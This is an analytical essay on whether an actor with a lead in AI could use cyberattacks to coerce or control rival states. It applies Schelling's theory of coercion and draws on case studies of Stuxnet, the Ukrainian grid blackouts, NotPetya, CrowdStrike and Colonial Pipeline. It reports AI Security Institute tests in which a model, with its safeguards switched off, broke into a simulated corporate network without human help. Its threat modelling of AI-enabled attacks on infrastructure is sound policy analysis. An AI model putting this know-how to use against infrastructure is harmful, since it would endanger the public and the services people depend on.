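# Cyberattack as a route from AI capability to political coercion

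## Coercion, control and the argument from speed

A cyberattack is the deliberate use of software to enter, disrupt or damage other people's computers or the equipment those computers run. States and criminals have long used cyberattacks to spy, steal and extort. Writers on AI policy have more recently considered the larger possibility that an actor with far better AI than its rivals could use cyberattacks to coerce them and eventually govern them. Coercion means getting someone to act by threatening harm that they can avoid by complying.

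This route attracts interest because AI systems can improve a great deal in a few months, while armies, factories and robots take years to build. If power over others depends on such things, whoever has the best AI may lose the lead before gaining any power from it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers a United States that acquires powerful AI well before other countries, includes "wonder weapons", devastating cyberattacks and foreign influence operations among the uses of such a lead. Weapons have to be manufactured, but a cyberattack might avoid that delay because it works on machines the target has already installed and connected.

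### Physical lag

Physical lag is the time needed to build, deliver and install machines, or to train and move people, before anyone can use a capability. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that major American weapon programmes take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability. Even the Pentagon's fast track allows five years. These are peacetime figures from a slow bureaucracy, and a country in a hurry would be faster.

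Robot production makes the size of the advantage easier to judge. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. World output of precision gears would limit production to roughly 500,000 humanoids a year until suppliers expanded. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million robots a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible.

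Their estimate assumes that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion, and it mostly leaves out robots that build robots. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* drops that restriction and projects that physical output in a fully automated economy would double roughly every year. Even at that rate, which would be extraordinary by any historical standard, a tenfold increase would take more than three years. Drones are harder to reconcile with the argument that physical production takes a long time to expand. Denain and Rivière note that makers of small attack drones for the war in Ukraine began in artisan workshops, without purpose-built factories, and grew to produce over two million a year.

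Whether a lag of this size protects anyone depends on how long the lead lasts and what the leader can do with it in that time. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". That would require a way to use the lead within months, and cyberattack is the obvious candidate.

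Software does move at the required pace. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models on hacking tasks and ranks the tasks by how long a human expert would need. As of February 2026, the length of task that the best models could finish four times out of five had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and the next two models it tested exceeded that trend. More recently, AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in just over five hours without human help, as reported in Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) adds that the testers had planted no route in, and that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.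 Nobody was defending the network, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The test shows how fast an AI system can break into an undefended office network. It did not measure whether one could stop a power station, or what a government would concede to get the power back.

### Borrowed machines

Most essential services run on two sets of computers. Office networks handle email, records, billing and scheduling. Operational technology consists of the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and switches. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology says that all critical infrastructures use operational technology.

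Services differ in how much they rely on operational technology and on information technology. In an electricity grid, controllers open and close switches while office systems forecast demand and bill customers. A fuel pipeline has controllers on its pumps and valves, but an operator that loses its office network may no longer know whose fuel it is moving. Water companies use controllers to pump water and dose it with chemicals. Payments depend almost entirely on records and messages between banks, though the data centres use operational technology for cooling and backup power. Hospitals depend on patient records and laboratory results, as well as automated ventilation, lifts and door locks.

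According to NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), early control systems were isolated and ran on specialised hardware and software. Operators then connected them to business networks, added remote access and adopted standard computers and operating systems. These changes were convenient but removed much of the isolation, so an intruder who breaks into an office computer may now be able to reach the systems that control physical equipment such as pumps.

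Six terms recur in accounts of what intruders do.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | A flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use | A water company's remote-access program still accepts the factory password |
| Exploit | Code or a method that makes use of a vulnerability | A doctored invoice takes over the computer of the clerk who opens it |
| Zero-day | A vulnerability for which no fix exists because the supplier does not yet know of it | Someone finds a flaw in a popular email program and tells nobody |
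| Worm | Malicious software that spreads from machine to machine by itself | A program lands on one hospital computer and reaches the rest overnight |
| Wiper | Malicious software that destroys data and offers no way to recover it | A program overwrites a bank's customer records |
| Ransomware | Malicious software that locks data so that the attacker can demand payment for its return | A program scrambles a clinic's appointment book and displays a price for the key |

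One piece of software can fit several of these descriptions. NotPetya, which spread out of Ukraine in 2017, was a worm and a wiper that posed as ransomware. Zero-days matter most for an argument about AI, because defenders have no fix to install. SecurityWeek reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had found two on its own during testing. OpenAI counts a model as a "Critical" cybersecurity risk if, among other criteria, it can develop working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help.

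Once inside operational technology, an attacker can use the owner's equipment against the owner. NIST lists unauthorised commands that damage or shut down machinery, false readings that lead operators into mistakes, and interference with safety systems. Stuxnet used methods like these to damage Iranian uranium centrifuges. The attacker avoids the physical lag of building factories and shipping hardware because the target installed the equipment years ago. The lag may even fall on the victim, who has to wait for replacements to be manufactured if an attack destroys costly, hard-to-replace equipment.

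An attacker who takes over machines remotely has limited control of them, because the owner still has physical possession and can disconnect a machine or run it by hand. NIST advises operators to design systems that can fall back from full automation to an emergency mode and then to manual operation. The machines can also do only what their makers designed them to do. An attacker can stop a pump or run it when it should be off, but cannot use it to guard a ministry or collect taxes.

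### Brute force, coercion and compellence

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), a book about bombing, blockade and nuclear threats, the American economist Thomas Schelling explained what an attacker can gain by causing harm. The same reasoning applies to stopping a pump. The opening chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, separates brute force, which takes or destroys something regardless of what the opponent wants, from coercion, which uses the power to hurt as a bargaining tool. Coercion works best when the coercer holds the harm in reserve. Brute force, Schelling writes, "can only accomplish what requires no collaboration". You can knock a man out by force, but to make him walk to jail you need a grip that hurts when he resists and eases when he complies.

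Several conditions follow. The victim has to expect the harm, know what the coercer wants and believe that complying will prevent the harm. Compliance also has to cost the victim less than the harm would. These conditions fit into a simple inequality. Let H be the harm, p the chance of suffering it after refusing, q the chance of suffering it even after complying, and C the cost of complying. Refusal costs pH on average and compliance costs C + qH, so a victim who weighs only these costs complies when

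C < (p − q)H.

A threat can therefore fail in four ways. The victim may doubt that the attacker will act (low p), may expect to suffer anyway (high q), may be able to bear the harm (low H), or may find the demand intolerable (high C). Good backups and manual controls reduce H. A wiper that has already run gives the attacker no bargaining power over the data it destroyed, because compliance cannot bring the data back. The attacker can only threaten another attack. Ransomware suits coercion better because the attacker can offer a decryption key in return for compliance.

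In the next chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling divides coercion again, this time into deterrence, a threat meant to stop someone from acting, and compellence, a threat meant to make someone change what they are doing. Deterrence is easier. The deterring side sets up its tripwire and waits, indefinitely if necessary, and the other side complies by doing nothing. Compellence needs a deadline, and the coercer usually has to start the punishment and continue it until the victim gives way. The punishment must therefore be something the coercer can tolerate for that long and is able to stop. Assurances are also harder, because a victim ordered back one mile has little reason to believe it won't be ordered back another.

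In one of Schelling's illustrations, landlords who want a tenant out seldom use force. They turn off the water and electricity and let the discomfort build slowly. No single moment calls for a violent response, and the decision to leave rests with the tenant. A state that used cyberattacks to interfere with another's utilities might hope for the same effect. But a government under pressure to hand over its authority is in a different position from the tenant, because the attacker doesn't own the country and the government has no other country to move to.

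Schelling also notes that the same harm can be coercive at one level and only a nuisance at another. The bombing of London in 1940 terrified people, but Churchill saw it as a source of inefficiency because it made them late for work. Blackouts could similarly hurt households, which have no power to grant the attacker's demand, much more than they hurt the cabinet.

### Disruption, leverage and control

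Public discussion tends to conflate disruption, coercive leverage and political control. Disruption means that a service stops or degrades. Coercive leverage is the ability to win concessions through a threat, whether or not anyone carries it out. Political control is the lasting ability to make officials, forces and the public obey. A blackout is evidence of disruption, but it does not prove that hackers could win concessions or take over a country. Evidence of leverage would be a concession that the victim would not otherwise have made, and evidence of control would be obedience that continues after the emergency has passed.

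The strongest claims about AI concern control. *Demonstrating Restraint* defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely. Winning a single concession, even a large one, falls far short of this.

Political philosophers have long tied government to standing, organised coercion. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* recounts, Hobbes thought that agreements hold only where some power exists to punish those who break them. Locke described political power as a right to make laws with penalties and to use the force of the community to carry them out. A ruler's threats work through people who obey, in the police, courts, tax offices and army, and a cyberattacker lacks such people. Denmark, one of Schelling's examples, submitted in the Second World War with little destruction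 because the threat of violence was enough, but German troops then occupied the country for five years. An AI-enabled coup would start differently, since its leaders would already hold positions inside the institutions that people obey.

### The five steps

Laid out in full, the argument from speed has five steps, and each rests on conditions of its own.

1. Prepare. The attacker finds vulnerabilities, builds exploits and gains hidden access to important systems in peacetime, which specialists call pre-positioning. A lead in AI has to yield access to enough of the systems that matter, and the access has to survive until the attacker needs it.
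2. Disrupt. The attacker must be able to turn access into serious harm at a chosen moment. The harm has to outlast backups and manual working, and it must not spill over onto the attacker's own economy, which may run the same software.
3. Demand. The target has to know what the attacker wants and by when, and has to believe both in further harm and in relief. An attacker who proves the threat by using it also shows defenders where to look.
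4. Obtain a concession. Yielding must look cheaper to the target than holding out, repairing the damage or striking back, and the people under pressure must have the authority to deliver what the attacker wants.
5. Hold control. Officials, forces and the public must go on obeying after the window of advantage closes. That window is the period in which an attacker's lead is usable, before defenders fix the flaws or rivals catch up.

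The conclusion holds only if all five steps succeed. If each step had a 70 percent chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, the whole chain would have about a 17 percent chance. Lesser aims need fewer steps, so a criminal who wants a ransom can stop at the fourth.

The steps in the chain also differ in speed. AI can shorten preparation, and a prepared attack can run in minutes. From the third step on, much of the timing depends on the target, whose ministers have to meet, argue and decide. An attacker can set a deadline, but a short one rules out any demand that takes long to fulfil. The fifth step has no end date. It also makes the inequality harder to satisfy on both sides, because surrendering authority is about the largest concession a government can make (a very high C) and leaves it less able to refuse the next demand (a higher q). Schelling held that compliance stretched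 over time needs a pledge, a hostage or a threat that the coercer can repeat. A cyberattacker whose access depends on unfixed flaws may have trouble repeating its threat.

An attacker could also skip the bargaining and use cyberattack as brute force, disabling a rival's data centres or military networks for long enough to build robots and weapons undisturbed. This needs only the first two steps and no cooperation from the victim. But physical lag matters again, because the disruption would have to last as long as the building does.

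## How software disables machines and services: Stuxnet and NotPetya

Stuxnet is the best-documented case of a cyberattack used as brute force. The worm broke uranium centrifuges in Iran while the plant's operators saw normal readings, and it took years to prepare. NotPetya, which Russian hackers released in 2017, took about six months to prepare and disabled companies in dozens of countries, including some in Russia.

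### Stuxnet

Iran enriches uranium at Natanz in centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms move toward the wall. The lighter atoms, which reactors and bombs need, stay nearer the middle. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so the plant links 164 of them into a cascade. By November 2009 it had installed 8,692 of its basic model, the IR-1.

In the mid-2000s the United States feared that the plant would give Iran the means to build a nuclear bomb, and Israel was pressing for an airstrike. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) recounts that President George W. Bush disliked both supporting a strike and relying on talks, so he asked for a third option. That option became Olympic Games, a covert American and Israeli programme to sabotage the plant through its own control computers. Most of what the public knows about the decision comes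 from officials who talked to David Sanger of the New York Times. Neither government has formally acknowledged the operation.

Lennart Maschmeyer, a security researcher at ETH Zürich, puts Stuxnet's development time at five years in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021). The attackers had to learn which controllers ran the plant and how its engineers had arranged the cascades, and both were hard to find out. Albright, Brannan and Walrond point out in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010) that even the international inspectors who regularly visited Natanz did not know which devices set the motors' speed.

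The attackers also needed centrifuges to test the worm on. Sanger and two colleagues reported in 2011 that Israel had tested it at its Dimona nuclear site on machines virtually identical to Iran's. Sanger later reported that American laboratories had built replicas from centrifuges that Libya gave up in 2003, and had run some of them until they broke. Libya and Iran had bought the same Pakistani design from the same smuggling network. Without that coincidence, the attackers would have had to build the test machines from scratch. The software thus depended on scarce hardware and on people who understood uranium enrichment, contrary to the argument from speed, which assumes that software is free of physical delays.

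The plant's control computers weren't connected to the internet, so the worm had to arrive on a removable drive. Albright and colleagues suggest that employees may have unknowingly carried it in after using infected computers elsewhere.

Stuxnet attacked the centrifuges in two ways. An early version, apparently active by late 2007, secretly closed valves in six of the 18 cascades in a module of the plant, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5* (2013). In *To kill a centrifuge*, the control-systems specialist Ralph Langner found that this version was designed to damage the rotors through excess pressure, and that between 2008 and 2009 the attackers switched to the much simpler method of changing the motors' speed.

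Albright and colleagues describe the later method, drawing on an analysis by the security company Symantec. Stuxnet commanded the motors to speed up for 15 minutes, waited about 27 days, slowed them down for 50 minutes, waited another 27 days and repeated the cycle. At the highest commanded speed, the rotor wall would have moved at 443 metres per second, compared with a normal 334. The aluminium tube can withstand about 440 to 450. Stress in a spinning tube rises with the square of its speed, so it would have increased by about three quarters. The motors may not have reached that speed in 15 minutes, but the tubes could have failed at a lower one.

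During an attack, Stuxnet switched off the alarms that would have warned of a change in speed. It also replayed sensor readings from weeks before, so the plant appeared to operators to be running normally. Aanonsen writes that the managers at Natanz were convinced that human error had caused the damage. The IR-1's poor quality made this easier to believe. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects the plant, told Albright and colleagues that up to 10 percent of the machines could fail in an ordinary year.

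The need for secrecy limited how much damage Stuxnet could do, because a sudden collapse of the whole plant would have started a search for the cause. In *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014), an exchange of letters with Kello, a fellow scholar of international relations, Jon Lindsay argues that this restraint showed how much the planners worried about getting caught. Iran's defences were weak at the time. The plant relied on default passwords and had not fixed publicly known flaws.

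### What Stuxnet achieved

Albright and colleagues inferred the estimate of about 1,000 lost centrifuges from IAEA inspection reports. In June 2009, 12 of the 18 cascades in a module called A26 were enriching uranium. By November, the number had fallen to six. After a serious problem around the turn of the year, the February 2010 report listed 11 cascades, with 1,804 centrifuges, as disconnected. Albright and colleagues estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges.

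At a failure rate of 10 percent a year, a plant of this size would lose roughly 220 centrifuges every three months. Losing 1,000 in about three months was therefore four or five times the usual rate, but only slightly more than the plant might lose to ordinary breakage in a year. The plant's designers had also planned for broken machines to be easy to replace.

Iranian officials played down the damage. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted in November 2010 that hostile software had caused problems in a "limited number" of centrifuges, while the head of the atomic energy organisation said that Iran had found the virus before it could do harm. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the motor-control devices that Stuxnet looked for, and they acknowledged that a batch of badly made centrifuges might also have failed together. But the machines in A26 had run for many months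 before they broke, which a manufacturing fault does not easily explain. Barzashka (2013) went further in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calling the evidence of the worm's impact circumstantial and inconclusive and arguing from the data that Stuxnet may even have benefited Iran overall.

Estimates of the delay differ more than estimates of the damage. Officials in the Obama administration told Sanger that the operation had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. A February 2011 follow-up study by the Institute for Science and International Security, where Albright and colleagues work, was more cautious. It found the effect "significant", as Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) reports, but concluded that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion without delaying the build-up of enriched uranium. *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack*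 (Warrick, 2011) describes hundreds of new machines arriving to replace the broken ones.

Some of this disagreement disappears if we separate the number of centrifuges lost from the amount of uranium produced. A plant can lose a tenth of its centrifuges and still produce more if the remaining ones run better or longer. Output at Natanz rose in the same three months that A26 failed. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, notes that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.

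The best argument for a larger effect is that Stuxnet used up scarce centrifuge materials. The Iran Times quotes the institute's estimate that Iran may have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges. Iran had installed about 9,000 and lost perhaps 1,000 to ordinary breakage, so replacing another 1,000 would have brought its total use close to the low end of that estimate. It would then have had to smuggle in more materials before it could expand. Even so, a two-year delay seems hard to reconcile with the uranium figures, and the officials who gave the two-year estimate had an interest in the operation's reputation.

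Lindsay's main study of the case is *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013). Lindsay found that a strong state had used Stuxnet against a weaker one and gained a marginal advantage, and that turning software into a weapon had been so complicated that few others could have done it. These findings supported the opposite of what many American officials and commentators believed at the time, which was that the internet favoured weak states over strong ones and attackers over defenders, and that anonymity undermined deterrence. Lindsay also argues that cyberattack is most attractive when deterrence works, because a state that fears open war looks for something milder. Lindsay cites a reported $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme, which excludes the agencies, expertise and infrastructure that the United States and Israel already had.

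The high cost may reflect the skills of the 2000s, and a later attacker with better tools might spend less. That possibility weakens the point about complexity. It weakens Lindsay's point about marginal gains less, because Iran's ability to replace centrifuges did not depend on the cost of the attack.

Stuxnet was sabotage, and it is poor evidence that cyberattacks can coerce anyone. The UN Security Council had ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, but nobody told Iran that its centrifuges would keep breaking until it obeyed, and nobody could have done so without revealing the worm. Iran did not know that it was under attack, so it could not decide whether to give in. Stuxnet also did not last as a weapon. Copies spread far beyond Natanz, and a Belarusian antivirus company found one in June 2010. Security experts around the world then analysed the worm and published fixes, which Iran got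 for free.

### Ukraine's power grid

In December 2015 hackers caused a blackout in western Ukraine. Maschmeyer, who interviewed Ukrainian specialists and collected the technical reports, attributes it to Sandworm, a group within the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

Sandworm began its attack in May 2014 by emailing employees of energy companies from a Portuguese university's server. The emails carried an attachment about Ukraine's railways. After somebody opened it, the hackers needed five months to get from the office network to the systems that control the grid, and another fourteen to learn how to operate them.

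On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, the hackers entered commands by hand and disconnected about thirty substations belonging to three companies. Around 230,000 people lost power. The hackers flooded the companies' telephone lines so customers could not get through, and an hour and a half later they tried to delete the data on the affected computers. Engineers switched to manual control and restored the supply within six hours. The outage affected less than 1 percent of the population and about 0.015 percent of a day's electricity use.

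The attackers worked for nineteen months to cause a six-hour blackout, and their success depended on the victims' carelessness. All the companies had discovered the intrusion months earlier, but none reported it or acted on it.

Sandworm returned a year later with more advanced software that could operate grid equipment automatically. Shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016, it shut down a substation near Kyiv and cut 202.9 megawatts, enough, by Maschmeyer's calculation, to supply about 600,000 Ukrainian households. The national grid company had learned from the first attack, so it switched straight to manual control and fully restored power in 75 minutes. According to the industrial security firm Dragos, software of this kind could in theory have caused outages lasting a few days. Analysts also found a component that could have led to physical damage, but its commands had no effect because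 the hackers had misunderstood how the equipment handled network addresses.

Both blackouts were short because workers could still go to the switches and operate them by hand. Maschmeyer describes the plants hit in 2015 as Soviet-era, and a utility with more automation and fewer staff might have taken longer to recover. The attackers' mistake in 2016 was also an ordinary one, which a better-prepared attacker could avoid. The two blackouts show that months of hidden access may yield only hours of disruption, but they do not prove that all grids are safe. Nobody issued a demand in either attack. Some observers took the first blackout as revenge for the sabotage of power lines to Crimea a month earlier, but Maschmeyer found no conclusive evidence for this.

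### NotPetya

Sandworm's next large operation targeted office computers rather than controllers and substations. Office computers differ much less from one organisation to the next. Sandworm reached them through a small software company.

Intellect Service, a family firm in Ukraine, makes M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many businesses there use for their taxes. Like most software, M.E.Doc regularly fetches updates from its maker. At least one of the firm's servers had not received security updates since 2013. Sandworm broke in and could then send its own software to every customer as an update. The hackers rehearsed by trying the method on two financial institutions early in 2017 and, in May, sending out a smaller program that infected 134 victims.

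They distributed NotPetya on 22 June 2017 and triggered it on 27 June. The worm spread automatically between computers on each infected network, then scrambled the contents of their disks. One Ukrainian specialist, extrapolating from the companies he had helped, roughly estimated to Maschmeyer that it disabled 500,000 computers in Ukraine alone. Maschmeyer also cites an estimate that the attack reduced Ukraine's 2017 economic output by about 0.5 percent.

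Infected computers displayed a ransom demand, but paying was useless. To sell the data back, an attacker has to know which key each victim needs. Analysts at the security company Kaspersky found that the identification code NotPetya displayed was a random string unrelated to the key that had encrypted the disk, so the attackers could not have worked out how to restore the data. Victims could only rebuild their systems from backups, if they had them.

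#### Damage outside Ukraine

The worm spread through company networks that cross borders. A multinational with an office in Ukraine needed Ukrainian accounting software, and one infected computer there could expose its machines everywhere else. Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Wired, 2018) describes how this happened to Maersk, the Danish shipping company, after a finance executive in Odesa asked the IT staff to install the accounting software M.E.Doc on a single computer.

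Maersk carried close to a fifth of the world's container trade. The attack disrupted 17 of its 76 port terminals, where gates stopped working and lorries queued outside. The staff had backups of most servers but could not find a working copy of the directory that records who may use what on the network. They eventually found one in Ghana, on a machine that a power cut had disconnected before the worm could reach it. Maersk's chairman later said the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days, during which employees handled much of the business by hand. Volumes fell by only about 20 percent. Maersk put its loss at $250 million to $300 million.

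The American drug company Merck took longer to recover than the shipping company Maersk. A month after the attack, Merck told investors that it had largely restored packaging but was still not producing its active ingredients in bulk. It later borrowed doses of its human papillomavirus vaccine from the US government's stockpile to meet demand. Greenberg puts Merck's loss at $870 million.

The usual estimate of the total damage, $10 billion, comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, then President Trump's homeland security adviser, confirmed to Greenberg. The White House has not published the calculation. Greenberg gives individual losses for six large companies, which add up to about $2.3 billion, so outsiders cannot check most of the total. The $10 billion figure is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best. Ukraine's economy produced about $112 billion in 2017, and a loss of 0.5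 percent of that output is less than $600 million. Lost output and company losses are different measures, but the comparison suggests that most of the financial damage fell on bystanders.

Some of NotPetya's victims were Russian, including the state oil company Rosneft. Maschmeyer counts affected organisations in 65 countries. Researchers at the antivirus company ESET concluded that the attackers had underestimated how far the worm would spread. Greenberg reports another view, that Russia wanted to punish anyone who did business in Ukraine. This would explain the foreign victims in general, but it hardly explains why Rosneft was hit.

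Russia gained little politically. Ukraine continued to move closer to the European Union, and the United States imposed sanctions and later charged six GRU officers. Because Russia denied involvement and made no demands, Ukraine could not have obtained relief by making concessions.

### The CrowdStrike failure

NotPetya started from a supplier little known outside Ukraine. An accident in July 2024 gave some idea of what might happen if a larger supplier failed.

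CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells software that watches for intruders. It does this at the deepest level of Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a routine update with such an error. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, according to Microsoft. That was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but they belonged to organisations that buy this kind of protection, such as airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters.

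Many of the computers could not start up properly, so they could not download a repair, and technicians had to go from machine to machine. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Ten days after the failure, CrowdStrike said that about 99 percent of its customers' Windows machines were running its software again. The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had lost $5.4 billion.

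An attacker in control of the same update channel could have done more damage. CrowdStrike's error left the data on the disks intact, and the company explained within hours what had happened and how to fix it. A deliberate attack could have destroyed the data, and nobody would have published instructions for recovery. But security companies guard their update systems far better than Intellect Service did. The accident is good evidence of how widely a harmful update can spread, but we can infer little from it about how easily someone could spread one on purpose.

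The CrowdStrike failure also differed from NotPetya in where it did damage. China mostly escaped because few companies there use CrowdStrike. A corrupted update that cannot copy itself affects only the supplier's customers, so an attacker can reduce the damage to its own side by choosing a supplier its own side does not use. This becomes easier the more software markets divide along political lines.

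### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer attributes the disappointing results of such operations to a "subversive trilemma" between speed, intensity and control. An attacker who improves one tends to lose some of the other two, and can maximise at most two at once. Speed is the time from an operation's start to its effect. Intensity combines the severity of the harm to each target with the number of targets. Control covers both the system and the consequences of the operation.

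A cyberattack works through someone else's system and usually fails if the owner discovers it early. An attacker in a hurry has less time to study the system and makes more mistakes. Reaching more machines, or more sensitive ones, gives more people a chance to notice. Confining the harm to chosen targets takes more research and rules out a worm that spreads freely. Maschmeyer expects most operations to be too slow, too weak or too unreliable to change the balance of power, except in rare cases when the hackers are both very skilled and very lucky.

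Stuxnet fits this well. Its makers wanted serious physical damage and close control, and spent five years on it. NotPetya also fits, since it was quick to make and had enormous effects, but its makers could not control it. Sandworm's next attempt, BadRabbit, in October 2017, reused much of NotPetya's code, but the hackers made the encryption reversible and required each victim to click on a fake update to trigger it. It took twelve months to prepare and reached about 200 targets.

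The blackouts are a less convincing test. Maschmeyer rates the 2016 attack as more intense than the 2015 one because its software could have done more damage, although the outage was much shorter. The 31 months of preparation include the 19 months before the first blackout, so the new work took only 12. Maschmeyer's treatment of BadRabbit as a well-controlled operation is also questionable, because 65 percent of the victims were in Russia, a strange result for a Russian intelligence service in control of its software. Some technical evidence suggests that BadRabbit may have been a decoy for a separate attack on Ukrainian infrastructure.

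Maschmeyer's sample is also small. It covers five operations against one country, four of them by the same group, and includes no case that tests one of the study's four predictions, that a gain in speed alone reduces both intensity and control. But Russia had unusual advantages in Ukraine: spies in Ukrainian institutions, a shared language and familiar industrial equipment. If the trade-offs limited Sandworm there, they should be at least as severe for attackers elsewhere.

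In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022), Jason Healey, a scholar of cyber conflict, accepts that the trade-offs exist but disputes the conclusion, arguing that the assessment ignores key factors. In Aanonsen's summary, Healey objects that one operation can hit many systems at once and that repeated operations can add up. Healey also thinks the record looks mild partly because states have not yet been "willing to play for higher stakes". A government that feared for its survival might accept collateral damage that others avoid. Maschmeyer replied in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022) that operations tend to become less effective as the goal becomes more important and more urgent.

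Healey's point about stakes seems right, and it matters here because an actor hoping to turn a short lead in AI into power might not mind losing control of a worm. But a worm like NotPetya would help that actor only to cause damage, not to coerce, because the actor could not spare a victim who complied.

Pre-positioning also weakens the trilemma. Maschmeyer's measure of speed counts all the preparation, so by that measure the 2015 blackout took 19 months, but for the electricity companies it took minutes. An attacker who finishes the slow work before a crisis loses little by it if the access survives. Here it survived only because the companies ignored what they had found. Maschmeyer allows that AI may improve control over large operations and may also help defenders detect them, which has to be judged on newer evidence. Maschmeyer also exempts ransomware from the trilemma because it has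 little relevance between states, though it is the kind of attack that most often ends in a payment.

The table therefore lists preparation and time to effect separately. CrowdStrike's failure was an accident, so it has no preparation time.

| Case | Preparation | Time to effect | Reach | Recovery | Degree of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet (about 2007–2010) | About five years | Months of short, repeated attacks | One plant, with an estimated 1,000 of 9,000 centrifuges lost; harmless copies elsewhere | Months; part of one module was still idle in August 2010 | High over the damage, low over the spread |
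| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | 19 months | Minutes | About 230,000 people | Up to six hours | Partial; engineers regained the switches by hand |
| Ukrainian grid, 2016 | 31 months, of which 12 followed the first blackout | Minutes | One substation, supplying the equivalent of about 600,000 households | 75 minutes | Low; the most destructive part failed |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Six months | Five days from the false update to activation, then hours or less | Organisations in 65 countries | Ten days for Maersk's main systems, more than a month for Merck's production | Very low; it hit Russian companies too |
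| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Soon after a victim installed the fake update | About 200 targets | Short; the encryption was reversible | Higher, though most victims were in Russia |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | None | 78 minutes until the company withdrew the update | About 8.5 million computers | Hours to days for most, about ten days for nearly all | None |

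## How disruption becomes a payment: Colonial Pipeline and ransomware

The attacks on Iran and Ukraine did a lot of damage, but none gave the victim a way to end it by complying. NotPetya displayed a ransom note, but no working recovery key existed. Ransomware gangs do offer a deal and quite often get paid, so ransomware is the best available evidence on how a cyberattack leads to a concession.

The most famous case is the attack on the Colonial Pipeline Company, which carries about 45 percent of the fuel used on the American East Coast. In May 2021 a gang called DarkSide locked its office computers, and the company paid a ransom the next day.

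### Colonial Pipeline, day by day

DarkSide was a service whose operators supplied ransomware to affiliates, who broke into companies, used it and shared the ransom with the operators. One of these affiliates logged in to Colonial's network on 29 April, according to *Prepared Statement* (2021) by Carmakal, chief technology officer of Mandiant, the security firm Colonial hired to investigate. The intruder used an employee's password on an old remote-access account that did not require a one-time code. Carmakal thought the employee had used the same password on another website and that hackers had got it from there, according to Route Fifty's *Lawmakers grill Colonial Pipeline CEO over ransomware payment* (2021).

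The hackers copied nearly 100 gigabytes of data in two hours and then locked the office systems. Just before five in the morning on Friday 7 May, an employee found the ransom note. The hackers demanded $4.8 million, or $9.6 million if the company delayed. Joseph Blount, Colonial's chief executive, said in *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021) that workers began closing the pipeline at 5:55 and had stopped all 5,500 miles of it by 6:10.

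The company therefore shut down the pipeline itself. Mandiant later found no evidence that the hackers had reached the operational technology, but on the first morning nobody knew whether they had. Blount told senators that even a one percent chance of this justified the shutdown, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022). CNN reported that Colonial shut down because it feared it could not work out what its customers owed, according to Mediaite's *Colonial Pipeline Shut Down Distribution Because It Couldn't Bill Customers*. Both reasons may have played a part. But Fox Business' *Colonial Pipeline CEO tells why he paid hackers a $4.4M ransom* reports that Colonial later moved fuel at normal levels while its billing system was still down, so the billing problem alone probably did not force the shutdown.

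That evening Blount decided to negotiate. Colonial dealt with DarkSide only through outside negotiators, and its advisers checked that the gang was not on the US sanctions list. On Saturday 8 May the negotiators paid 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million. Blount knew that the FBI advises against paying, but thought the decision was the company's to make. According to Colonial's answers to the Senate committee, it gave the FBI the bitcoin wallet's address the same afternoon.

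DarkSide sent a decryption tool. *Colonial Pipeline paid hackers nearly $5 million ransom in cryptocurrency* (Turton, Riley and Jacobs, 2021) reported that it was so slow that Colonial kept restoring its systems from its own backups. Carmakal later said that the tool worked, with some bugs, but that the backups alone would have been enough. Blount maintained that the keys had helped.

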